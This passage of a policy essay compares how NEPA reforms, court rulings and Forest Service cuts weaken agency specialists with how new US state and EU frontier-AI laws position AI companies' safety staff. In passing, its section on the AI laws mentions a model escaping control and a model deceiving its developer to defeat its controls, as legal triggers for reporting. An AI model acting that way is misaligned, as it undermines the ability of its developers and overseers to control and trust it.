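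DHS was still buying surveillance technology, so it still needed privacy assessments. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* reports that in September 2026 the department's immigration enforcement agency awarded a $125 million contract for services that could monitor a million people and identify possible crimes before they happened.

The same article describes a departmental directive on AI that took effect that month. The previous version made the chief privacy officer responsible for ensuring that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, echoing the 2002 law that created the post. The new one makes the officer responsible only for ensuring that AI complies with existing protections. The directive cannot change the statute, but it gives a cautious officer a reason to do less.

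The directive also lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its ban on improper large-scale surveillance, if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that neither the privacy office nor the civil rights office would independently review a waiver, and that the department need not tell Congress or the public about it. Kelly's influence had depended on her ability to take disputes outside the department, and her successors may not learn of a waiver in time to do that.

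OMB requires agencies to assess AI systems that significantly affect people's rights or safety, and to list how they manage the risks. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that in July 2026 Customs and Border Protection, part of DHS, decided that a mobile identity system for travellers was no longer in this category. The agency deleted the risk information it had published and did not explain the change, so outsiders cannot tell whether any privacy specialist agreed to it.

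## Narrower court review and agency staffing since 2023

Homeland Security's privacy office lost influence through decisions inside one department, whereas specialists who work under NEPA face pressure from all three branches of government. Since 2023, Congress has set deadlines for their work, the White House has withdrawn the common rules for it, and the Supreme Court has told judges to defer more to agencies. The Forest Service has also lost about a sixth of its employees. These changes have weakened both the specialists inside agencies and the litigants outside them, on whom Taylor's argument depends.

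### Deadlines and a new kind of plaintiff

In June 2023 Congress wrote time and page limits into NEPA. The law now limits an EIS to 150 pages, or 300 if the proposal is extraordinarily complex, and an environmental assessment to 75. An agency must finish an EIS within two years and an assessment within one. It can extend a deadline after consulting the applicant, but only for as long as it needs, and it must tell Congress each year which deadlines it missed.

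The page limits probably matter less than the deadlines, because they exclude citations and appendices. The Sandy Butte statement, at almost 150 pages with twelve appendices, would have just about complied. A specialist can still put a full report in an appendix, where a judge can find it, though a ranger may overlook it. Shorter documents might even help a biologist whose warning would otherwise be lost in 600 pages of padding, a problem Karkkainen complained of in the older statements.

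The new two-year limit for impact statements is less than half the average time agencies took for the statements they completed in 2012. An inventory of a river's fish, which might have taken a year at Gillham Dam, would fit within that limit if somebody asked for it at the start, but it would hardly fit within the one year allowed for a short assessment.

The deadlines also reduce the delay that a specialist's warning can cause a manager. In the invented timber sale, the biologist's influence came largely from the years of delay that a full EIS would bring. The deadlines now allow only one more year for the full statement than for the short assessment, which also weakens the incentive to soften a project so that it stays below the threshold. The size of both effects depends on whether agencies meet the deadlines, which they can extend.

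Congress also let project sponsors, such as companies seeking permits, sue over missed deadlines. A sponsor can ask a court to set a new date, normally no more than 90 days away. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) describes one of the first cases, which Signal Peak Energy filed in February 2024 over the review of a mine expansion in Montana. The court found that the company had sued too early, since the government might still meet the deadline or extend it, and the case ended after the agency issued its EIS in June 2025. The court also refused conservation groups' request to join the case, reasoning that the provision "does not appear to have been designed with conservation groups in mind".

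Project sponsors who can sue over missed deadlines give managers a reason to rush agency biologists, whereas the litigants Taylor describes gave managers a reason to listen to them. This matters most for mines, pipelines and other projects that private companies propose. A timber sale that the Forest Service plans itself has no obvious sponsor to bring such a suit.

Other amendments reduce the work an agency's own staff must do. A sponsor may now write the assessment under the agency's supervision, though the agency must evaluate it independently and take responsibility for it. An agency can adopt another agency's categorical exclusions. When it decides what level of review a project needs, it need not do new research unless that research is essential to choosing among the alternatives and its cost and duration are reasonable. Congress amended the Act again in 2025. Under the U.S. Code's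 *Project sponsor opt-in fees for environmental reviews*, a sponsor can pay a fee for a review with its own deadline, whether the sponsor or the agency writes it.

An agency that supervises a company's draft still needs a specialist who can judge whether, for example, the chapter on trout is accurate. But that specialist reviews a document about a design the company has already chosen. These amendments therefore put more specialists in the position of the Corps's separate environmental units, which reviewed reports but had less influence on plans.

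### The Council withdraws its rules

The Council on Environmental Quality first issued regulations in 1978, which standardized much of what the statute had left open. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Council to propose rescinding them. On 25 February it published a rule removing all of them, effective 11 April, and it confirmed the removal in January 2026. It told agencies to write or revise their own procedures within a year and to follow their existing practices in the meantime. The regulations might not have survived long anyway, because courts had recently questioned whether the Council had the authority to issue binding rules.

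One advantage of the old rules for a staff specialist was that they came from outside the agency. A hydrologist could tell a forest supervisor that the White House required a step, and neither the supervisor nor the Forest Service's parent, the Department of Agriculture (USDA), could change that. USDA now writes the rules, as it did the viability rule for wildlife.

### Seven County

The Surface Transportation Board, a federal agency, declined to study in detail the effects of other projects that the Uinta Basin Railway might encourage. An appeals court ruled against the Board, but on 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by eight votes to none in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Supreme Court found that the appeals court had failed to give the Board the "substantial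 judicial deference" that NEPA cases require, and had wrongly required it to consider upstream and downstream projects that were separate from the railway in time or place.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion addressed much more than the railway. According to Bloomberg Law, he told lower courts to "make a course correction" and complained that opponents had turned a modest procedural requirement into a tool for stopping or slowing construction. Three justices concurred on the narrower ground that an agency need not evaluate harm it cannot control.

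The ruling limits specialists by removing some subjects from the assessment and by making it safer for a manager to overrule them, provided that the manager gives a reason. An analyst who thinks a railway's main harm will come from what it makes possible elsewhere may have nowhere to put that forecast. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) lists the removal of subjects among the decision's effects, along with wider discretion for agencies and narrower review by courts.

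That proviso leaves specialists some leverage. The Congressional Research Service explains that a court can still reject an assessment if the agency entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence it had. A biologist's written objection is part of that evidence. The 2008 ruling against Shell's exploration plan was based on such a mismatch. An assessment is now much harder to challenge than before if the manager answered the biologist's objection point by point, but a manager who deletes the objection without explanation still risks having a court reject the assessment.

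Winning a lawsuit over an assessment may also achieve less than it used to. Cancelling the project's approval had been the ordinary remedy, but Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, a law firm's summary, notes that a court need not always do this while the agency redoes its analysis. Marotta, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, expects more projects to go ahead even where a court finds an error. If work can continue in the meantime, managers have less to fear from a bad assessment, much as Forest Service managers had little to fear from a slow owl study while timber sales continued.

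It is debatable how new this is. A Cato Institute commentary, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, notes that the Supreme Court had never ruled for a NEPA challenger before and did not do so in this case. According to the commentary, what changed is that the Court clearly rejected lower courts' strict enforcement of the procedures. The lower courts are the ones that matter to Taylor's argument, since almost no Forest Service case reaches the Supreme Court.

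### The Agriculture Department's new procedures

USDA used the ruling to rewrite its NEPA procedures within five weeks. USDA's interim rule, *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), appeared on 3 July and replaced the separate regulations of seven agencies, including the Forest Service, with one set for the whole department. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *NEPA — Forest Service*, the new rules reduce opportunities for public comment, narrow the effects agencies must analyse and let agencies decide whether to publish a draft EIS.

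The department finalized the rule, with minor changes, on 3 April 2026. USDA's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2026) gives three reasons: the Council had repealed the regulations that the department's own rules supplemented, Congress had amended the Act, and the Supreme Court had decided *Seven County*. It also quotes the Court's remark that "litigation-averse agencies" had been taking ever more time to write ever longer statements. The Court and the department thus treated the fear of litigation, which gives Taylor's specialists their leverage, mainly as a cause of paperwork.

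Making the draft optional could weaken specialists more than any other part of the rule. If nobody outside will see a draft, engineers and foresters lose one reason to fix a design's problems early. Outsiders also lose their best chance to learn what the agency's biologists think while the decision is still open. They may also have a harder time in court, because judges generally expect plaintiffs to have raised their objections with the agency first.

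The final rule does, however, help outsiders check the evidence for new categorical exclusions, because the department must now state in the Federal Register where to find the supporting records. The rule also requires officials to name the legal authority for any measure they adopt to reduce harm. That could discourage a ranger from promising to replant a slope, although one who cites the forest planning law may have no trouble.

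USDA received about 6,075 comments on the interim rule, about 5,020 of them identical form letters. Supporters described years of frustration getting timber, energy and other projects through reviews, and opponents described cases where their comments had improved a decision. The department acknowledged both and kept its approach. In January 2026 environmental groups sued, arguing that the department had unlawfully removed public participation from reviews of logging, mining, roads and drilling in the national forests.

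### How often anyone sues

Critics of NEPA litigation say that it mostly delays projects. The Regulatory Transparency Project, a Federalist Society programme, argues in a paper that environmental advocates have filed as many as 4,000 lawsuits since 1978. It says judges have used injunctions to delay hundreds or even thousands of federal projects, often for years, but concedes that "no one knows the true number". Critics reason that if a court can only order a better document, the public bears the delay and gets much the same project.

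The usual reply is that lawsuits are rare. The Congressional Research Service says that more than 100,000 federal actions a year are subject to NEPA and that plaintiffs have historically challenged fewer than 1 per cent of them. It also reports that some people call fears of delay "overblown". Even if all 4,000 suits had been filed within forty years, they would have averaged 100 a year, or about one for every thousand actions.

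This reply understates the risk to a manager with a large project. About 95 per cent of the actions fall under categorical exclusions, and many of those are too small for anyone to contest. About 4 per cent get a short assessment and at most 1 per cent a full EIS. If all 100 suits a year had concerned the 5,000 or so projects with a written assessment, the rate would be 2 per cent, and higher for timber sales, which draw a disproportionate share of suits. Neither set of figures includes how often agencies win or how long the delays last, so neither side can prove its case with them.

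Counts of lawsuits are also a poor measure of influence because they miss cases such as a ranger dropping a road after a biologist warns of a suit. Taylor argues that the prospect of delay makes such warnings effective, so evidence that lawsuits cause delay supports part of his account. The critics' stronger point is that a lawsuit can delay a project without improving it much, as at Gillham Dam, though Shell did replace its exploration plan after losing in court.

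Bixler, Bixler and colleagues (2016), in *Administrative and Judicial Review of NEPA Decisions*, reviewed 27 publications on what makes a challenge more or less likely. They report that plaintiffs sue the Forest Service under NEPA more often than they sue any other agency, and that the Service received an average of more than 400 administrative challenges a year from 2008 to 2012. Higher officials in the Service review these challenges before anyone can sue. Until early 2013, people generally brought them after a decision. Since then, they have had to object before the Service makes its decision final, while a specialist's advice can still change the outcome.

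In the studies that Bixler and colleagues reviewed, legal risk was higher for timber projects, for larger areas, and where staff or money was short. It was lower where analysis was more thorough and where one team member could work on the documents without other duties. A shortage of specialists should therefore increase legal risk. But under the deference that *Seven County* requires, courts may uphold less thorough documents, so a manager could lose half a team without noticing any difference in court rulings.

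### An exclusion struck down

Courts still rule against the Service. In 1992 it created Categorical Exclusion 6, which let it approve work to improve timber stands and wildlife habitat without an assessment if the work used no herbicides and needed no more than a mile of new road. The exclusion had no limit on area. Mother Jones' *Federal Judge Nixes Rule That Enabled Clearcutting* reports that by the early 2000s the Service was routinely using it for large commercial logging projects. WildEarth Guardians, an environmental group, reviewed 175 projects and found that the Service used this exclusion most, covering more than three million acres.

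In December 2021 and May 2022 the Forest Service used the exclusion to approve three thinning projects that together covered 29,000 acres of the Fremont-Winema National Forest in southern Oregon. WildEarth Guardians and two other groups sued. Judge Michael McShane at first held that they had waited too long to challenge a rule from 1992, but an appeals court disagreed and sent the case back. On 13 January 2026 McShane struck down the exclusion for all future projects and set aside the three approvals.

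The Service said it had based the exclusion on its experience with similar projects. McShane replied that it had not identified the evidence to which it applied that experience. Merrill reports in *Judge strikes down Forest Service logging loophole* that McShane accepted that an agency's expert judgement deserves deference, but held that a "bare assertion" of expertise could not replace an explanation. He found nothing in the record to show that the Service had considered the effects of thinning at any scale. The ruling came almost eight months after *Seven County* and shows that deference does not cover an analysis the agency never did.

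The decision does not affect existing contracts, and McShane did not decide whether thinning reduces the risk of wildfire. The Service can approve the same projects after an assessment, or look for another exclusion that fits. Congress created one in 2018 for removing hazardous fuel on up to 3,000 acres, and a bill before the Senate would raise the limit for such thinning to 10,000 acres. Nick Smith, speaking for the American Forest Resource Council, a timber industry group, said litigation like this takes proven tools away from managers trying to protect nearby communities.

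The ruling probably matters more to specialists than the 29,000 acres suggest. A Forest Service official had told the court in July 2025 that the exclusion was key to meeting Trump's order to expand timber production. Without it, a ranger who wants to thin 10,000 acres will often have to appoint a team, and the team's biologist will have to put an analysis in writing. Because the plaintiffs' complaint was about missing analysis, they did not need a leaked email or a dissenting biologist to win, so such cases depend less on insiders than Taylor's alliance would suggest. Insiders still sometimes sue as outsiders. For example, the employees' group that DeBonis founded joined a 2021 suit over roadside logging in Oregon (Daily Emerald, *Federal judge halts post-fire roadside logging project in the Willamette National Forest*).

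### Fewer people, in different places

Under Trump, the Forest Service's workforce has fallen by about 16 per cent, from more than 39,000 people to 33,000, according to KSAT's *Agriculture secretary says agency is “full-bore ahead” on Forest Service reorganization* (2026). These totals cover every kind of job, so they do not show how many of the roughly 6,000 people who left were wildlife biologists, hydrologists or archaeologists, which is the figure relevant to Taylor's argument.

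Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins wants to move many of the rest. She announced a reorganization of the department in July 2025, and the details for the Forest Service came on 31 March 2026. The plan would move the agency's headquarters from Washington to Salt Lake City and replace its nine regional offices with 15 state directors. Newsday (2026) reported at the time that the plan would affect research facilities in 31 states and that the department expected to finish the headquarters move by summer 2027. In September the department said it would keep open 41 research facilities it had considered closing but still planned to close 23.

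The department justified the move on grounds of geography and cost. Nearly 90 per cent of national forest land is in the West, and USDA (2026) said the move would bring leaders closer to the forests and communities they serve. The U.S. Forest Service told employees that the reorganization would not change any of its legal authorities, and that people whose posts moved could relocate, look for another federal job or leave. Chris Iverson, who spent almost three decades at the Service, told KSAT that the plan could cause the agency to lose experienced people and give governors more room to press the interests of the timber, grazing and energy industries.

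How closing the regional offices will affect specialists is harder to predict. Regional managers gained authority over the districts as lawsuits multiplied, so removing their layer might restore some of a district biologist's influence with the ranger. But a state director who meets regularly with the governor could replace that layer with one that has closer ties to industry, and a district that has lost its only hydrologist would have fewer colleagues elsewhere to consult.

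The current Forest Service chief, Tom Schultz, is a former timber industry lobbyist and the first chief from outside the agency's career ranks, according to Western Watersheds Project's *Trump shakeup of U.S. Forest Service garners legal challenge* (2026). The group is suing over the reorganization and may be biased against him, but his background is easy to check.

Unions, local governments and non-profit groups have fought the staffing changes in court since 2025. Judge Susan Illston stopped mass layoffs across several departments in May of that year, but the Supreme Court overturned her order in July (Lundquist, *Lawsuit seeks to stop USDA, USFS reorganization*). In the summer of 2026 the plaintiffs tried to add the USDA plan to the same case. Illston refused because it would make the case too complicated. She did not rule on whether the plan was lawful, and the plaintiffs filed a separate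 suit in September.

On 13 October Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily blocked the plan. USDA may not close Forest Service offices or move employees or their functions outside their local commuting area, according to FOX 13 News' *Federal judge blocks U.S. Forest Service relocation to Salt Lake City*. The department had told him it expected to relocate about 250 employees, while the plaintiffs said thousands would have to choose between moving and losing their jobs. He did not need to settle the number, according to KPCW's *Federal judge blocks Trump administration from moving Forest Service headquarters to Utah* (2026), because Congress had restricted reorganizations that affected more than ten staff and both figures were well above that.

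The National Law Review's *District Court Stays Planned USDA Reorganization* (2026) reports that the court stayed the reorganization because the department had spent money on purposes Congress had not contemplated when it appropriated the funds. The decision did not rest on NEPA. The order covers everyone affected, including employees who did not sue, but it lasts only until 11 December, when the spending laws expire. Chhabria pointed out that Congress could then drop the restrictions. The department has appealed, and Rollins said on 22 October that the administration remained "full-bore ahead".

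Environmental groups usually sue to defend a forest and rely on agency biologists for evidence, but in this case some joined the unions in suing to keep the staff. The plaintiffs also alleged that the department knew forced moves would drive out experienced people but never analysed how losing them would affect its ability to meet its legal duties. This allegation resembles a NEPA complaint, except that the unassessed impact is the loss of the agency's own expertise.

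### What Taylor's argument predicts

If Taylor was right, specialists and litigants each depend on the other, so losing both should cost more than the two separate losses would suggest. The Service's forests differ in how many specialists they have lost and in whether anyone nearby is willing to sue. This gives four situations, in which his argument would lead us to expect different results:

| | Active litigants | No active litigants |
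|---|---|---|
| **Specialists stayed** | Rangers still change projects on specialists' advice, though less often than before *Seven County* | Specialists go on objecting, and rangers overrule them more |
| **Specialists left** | More suits over missing analysis, as in the Oregon case | Rangers approve projects much as first proposed |

The roadless sales that went ahead over employees' objections are a precedent for the top right-hand cell. If forests in the bottom right-hand cell changed no faster than those in the top left, Taylor's two causes would look much less important than he thought, and public opinion or orders from Washington would look more important.

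Timing would help show whether the agency learned from the Act or was only constrained by it. If rangers have learned to keep roads off loose soil, the habit should last for years and fade as people retire. If the Act only constrained managers, they should start building roads there again within a planning cycle or two. The staff departures complicate this test, because an agency that quickly loses a sixth of its people also loses some of its habits.

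To run the comparison, researchers would need personnel records showing how many people in each occupation worked in each district, and when they left. They would also need each project's acres and miles of road, both as the Service first proposed it and in the decision the ranger signed. The difference would roughly measure how much the review changed the project. Spending on contractors would show whether a district had replaced its biologist or only bought a report. The new procedures make some of this harder to collect, since a forest that publishes no draft leaves one fewer version to compare.

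Even with good records, the timber order would make the effect of specialists hard to measure. It required the whole Service to produce more wood and came in the same year that the Court and the department changed the rules, so a rise in logging everywhere would not show whether specialists had made a difference. Differences between forests would be more informative, but people do not leave at random. Specialists whose advice was ignored may have left first, in which case the districts that lost most of their biologists would also be the ones where biologists had mattered least.

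## Assessment duties and safety staff at AI developers

While Congress and the Supreme Court narrowed what federal agencies must assess, several governments created assessment duties for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. These companies employ safety staff who test models for dangerous behaviour or advise on whether to train or release them. A researcher who finds that a model could help someone make a biological weapon is in much the same position as a Forest Service biologist who finds a hawk's nest in a timber sale, because someone else will decide what to do about it.

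Three US states have passed such laws. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed her state's law that December but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity". She had already agreed changes with legislators, and the amended version she signed on 27 March 2026 closely follows California's law, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

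The European Union's AI Act already binds companies that supply general-purpose models in Europe. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, and companies may show compliance by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories.

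### The companies and harms covered

The three state laws share most of their definitions. *California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the law, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that trains one is a frontier developer. It is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, and only large developers must assess harm and publish the results.

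Few companies meet both tests. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group Institute for Law & AI, reports that as of 26 January 2026 two companies were publicly known to be frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large. More companies have probably qualified since then. Even so, a safety researcher may see only a handful of releases a year, and so has fewer chances to argue a case than a biologist at a federal agency, who will soon have another after losing one.

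The states also define the harm narrowly. A "catastrophic risk" must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, a model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a model could threaten hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times without meeting this definition. The laws therefore do little for a researcher who studies, for example, how a chatbot affects suicidal users. Under NEPA, by contrast, a hydrologist can raise a concern about a single stream in an assessment.

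The European Code is broader, because signatories must cover the risks it specifies and also search for others, using incident reports, information about similar models and other sources. They must then develop scenarios for each risk they identify. This gives specialists in less familiar harms some claim on a company's attention, though the company decides which of these further risks are serious enough to count.

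### Jobs that existed before the laws

Taylor's argument starts with hiring, but state laws explain little of the safety hiring at the leading AI companies. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted and published safety frameworks voluntarily. If these companies have more safety staff in 2030 than in 2024, the laws will be only one possible reason.

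The laws may do more to protect existing jobs. Bell and Stoyanovich (2025), in *Making Transparency Advocates*, note that Microsoft disbanded an AI ethics team during layoffs in 2023. A large frontier developer that dismissed its safety staff would still have to assess catastrophic risk and publish a summary of the results with every new frontier model. It could pay consultants to do this, as federal agencies often have, because none of the state laws requires a company to use its own employees.

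Bell and Stoyanovich also tested whether training could produce internal advocates without any legal duty. They gave a two-hour workshop on explaining how algorithms work to 27 people from news organizations and technology start-ups. Four participants reported acting on it in the following days, including one who argued for transparency at a company-wide strategy meeting. The study had no comparison group, only 15 people completed both the before and after surveys, and none of the participants came from a frontier developer's safety team. Bell and Stoyanovich also cite earlier work which found that companies tend to adopt responsible practices in response to outside pressure, as Taylor would have expected.

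### A promise the company must keep

The main document under the state laws is the framework, in which a large developer describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets danger thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. The developer must publish the framework and comply with it.

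The duty to comply could make a framework stronger than an environmental impact statement. The Sandy Butte case settled that an impact statement need not commit an agency to any safeguard it discusses. But if an AI company's framework states that it will install certain filters before releasing a model that passes a test of biological knowledge, the company breaks the law by releasing the model without them. Safety staff who get a specific promise into the framework can therefore cite it in later arguments.

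Managers have an equally good reason to keep such promises vague, because a framework that commits the company to "appropriate" safeguards is hard to violate. California and Illinois require a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which might give New York officials grounds to reject an empty framework, if they are willing to argue about it. The state office that administers the law can also issue its own rules.

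A company can also change the promises in its framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nothing in the state laws prevents it from raising a danger threshold, releasing a model the next day and publishing its justification three weeks later. Managers may avoid a crude change because they would be embarrassed to justify it publicly. But a safety researcher whose influence depends on the framework can lose that influence when the company changes it, just as the Forest Service's biologists would have lost theirs if the Department of Agriculture had rewritten the viability rule.

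The European Code requires more steps before a release. Signatories must set criteria for acceptable risk and justify them. During development, they run lighter tests at trigger points chosen in advance, such as a certain amount of training computation. Before putting the model on the market, they identify its risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If not, they add safeguards and repeat the assessment. At least once a year, they must also check whether they have followed the framework, and record and explain any departures from it.

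The lighter tests matter because they bring safety staff in early. A researcher who first sees a model two weeks before launch is no better placed to change it than a Corps biologist who arrived after the district had settled the design. A warning halfway through training could still change the training data or the plan. The state laws require a review of the assessments as part of a decision to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and that decision may come much later.

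### Who writes, who objects and who decides

NEPA and the E-Government Act both make a particular official answerable for an assessment. The three state laws require "internal governance practices" but let the company decide who is answerable for an assessment, who writes it, whether the writer may record a dissent, and whether the person who decides on a release may also be in charge of sales.

The Code goes somewhat further. A signatory's framework must describe how the company divides responsibility for assessing and reducing risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the part of the Code on governance covers assigned responsibility and resources, notices to staff about whistleblower policy, and internal challenge to decisions. If a company takes these provisions seriously, a safety researcher could object openly without having to become a whistleblower. The Code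 still leaves the final decision to the company's managers.

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must judge whether the company has complied and assess its internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the law's requirements. The auditor will therefore have to examine whether the person in charge of safety has any power, which no court did for the Forest Service's biologists. An audit of this kind might have drawn attention to the State Department's weak arrangements for privacy.

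The requirement covers only senior people, and an auditor could satisfy it by copying an organization chart. The law does not define empowerment. An auditor could measure it by asking how often the head of safety had opposed a release, what happened each time, and whether that person could delay a launch without the chief executive's agreement. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. But the company chooses its auditor and can choose another the next year, so an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient.

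### An invented release

Under a hypothetical developer's framework, if a model gives untrained people substantial help with a dangerous pathogen, the developer must install filters that block such requests and have outside experts try to defeat the filters before release.

A biologist on the safety staff tests a new model two weeks before the planned launch. On most tasks it provides only information that people could find with a search engine, which the state laws do not count as a catastrophic risk. On two tasks, however, it corrects mistakes that usually defeat beginners. She writes that she cannot rule out that it would help them substantially. The head of safety shares her concern but notes that the framework does not cover uncertain results. An outside test of the filters would take a month, and customers are waiting. The executive in charge of the product releases the model with the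 filters but without the outside test. According to the published summary of the assessment, the model did not reach the threshold.

The biologist could argue that the summary is misleading, since the state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and the company would reply that two experts had disagreed. She could argue that the company broke its own framework, but the framework doesn't contain the provision she would need to show this. She could also report a danger to the public if she had reasonable cause to believe that it was specific and substantial and met the definition of catastrophic risk.

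California requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports, update the person who made the report every month, and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The directors might also learn of her objection too late, ten weeks after the launch. A lawsuit could have delayed the hypothetical timber sale, but the California law gives nobody a way to delay this launch.

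If the company had signed the Code, it would have had to decide explicitly whether the risk was acceptable and report to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In Illinois after 2028, an auditor might read the biologist's original draft months later, but only if the auditor thought to ask for it. Auditors are entitled to see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company published.

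### Who sees the assessment

The public sees only summaries. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The summary may say that none did. The developer may remove information to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Some of this secrecy is sensible. Publishing a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could be dangerous, unlike publishing a forecast of how much silt will enter a trout stream.

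But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the specialists' work, whereas documents published under NEPA often make such checks possible. An independent biologist who reads a one-paragraph summary of a test cannot tell whether the test was hard enough.

Governments see somewhat more than the public does. Large developers in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set themselves. New York and Illinois require the state's agreement to a different schedule. All three laws exempt these summaries from public records requests, so groups such as EPIC cannot use such requests to get them, as they have tried to do with federal privacy assessments. In Europe, signatories must give the AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days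 of confirming it.

Illinois officials may see only redacted audit reports. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of each report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If those officials ask for access, the company may still apply the permitted redactions. But another clause exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from public disclosure, so legislators evidently expected the state to obtain one sometimes.

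Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Most of these involve deaths, injuries or other harm that has already occurred. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers must report this even if nobody was hurt. Safety staff are most likely to notice it, and once one of them has documented it, a manager who kept it quiet would be breaking the law. On this narrow subject, safety staff have the sort of leverage Taylor described.

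### Who can go to court

The enforcement provisions of the three state laws differ little:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
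| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Section protecting whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

METR's (2026) comparison of the rules gives the same two starting dates for Illinois. In all three states, a company that discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The Attorney General, the state's chief law officer, takes the place of Taylor's outside litigants. New York and Illinois state explicitly that their laws give private parties no right to sue over violations. Under NEPA, many parties could sue and one determined plaintiff was enough to bring a case, whereas an AI company faces only one potential plaintiff in each state, who has many other duties and may know little about AI. The Institute for Law & AI argues that California's agencies will need specialized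 expertise to judge the reports they receive. It adds that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act unless a company breaks the law.

The penalties are also small compared with the companies' revenue. A million dollars is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue at which a developer counts as large. Managers may worry more about the headlines that a state lawsuit would bring, but how much will depend on whether any attorney general ever files one.

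Lawsuits on other grounds may matter more. All three state laws leave existing legal duties in place, so someone injured by a model could probably still sue for negligence. A published framework, or an internal assessment obtained through the court, might show that the company knew of the danger. A biologist's written warning would be valuable evidence in such a case, so the company's lawyers could advise managers to follow the warning, or advise staff not to put warnings in writing. The laws discourage keeping warnings out of writing only indirectly, by forbidding misleading statements and by requiring the company to keep the full text of what it redacts.

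Europe has the stronger remedy. Since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, the European Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls. A recall would cost a company far more than $1 million. But signing the Code does not prove a company has complied with the AI Act, and private groups cannot order recalls. Managers will have more reason to listen to safety staff if they believe the Commission might use its powers against a large American company.

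The federal government could also weaken the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. Some of its provisions could therefore fail to cover safety staff's work on a model for a federal customer.

### Protection for staff who object

SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law. California's general whistleblower law had protected only reports of violations. That older law now also protects any employee who reports a breach of SB 53.

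The definition of a covered employee is unclear. The Institute for Law & AI observes that it might include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks, and that a court may have to decide. An engineer who notices something alarming while fixing a different problem cannot be sure before speaking up that the law protects them. The law does not cover contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models by trying to make the models misbehave. It also does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation, such as losing access to models after an unfavourable report.

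An outside evaluator working at a company might strengthen the position of safety staff by supporting an employee's warning, as the National Academy of Sciences supported Donald Sweeney's criticism of the Corps. But a company may choose its evaluators, decide what they can see and decline to invite them back. An evaluator in that situation has about as much independence as the company allows. The annual auditors in Illinois are an exception because the law guarantees their access.

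Under SB 53, employees who suffer retaliation can sue, ask a court for a temporary order, and recover legal fees if they win. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. When deciding on a temporary order, the court must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees. A quick order might have helped Charles Monnett more than the money he eventually received.

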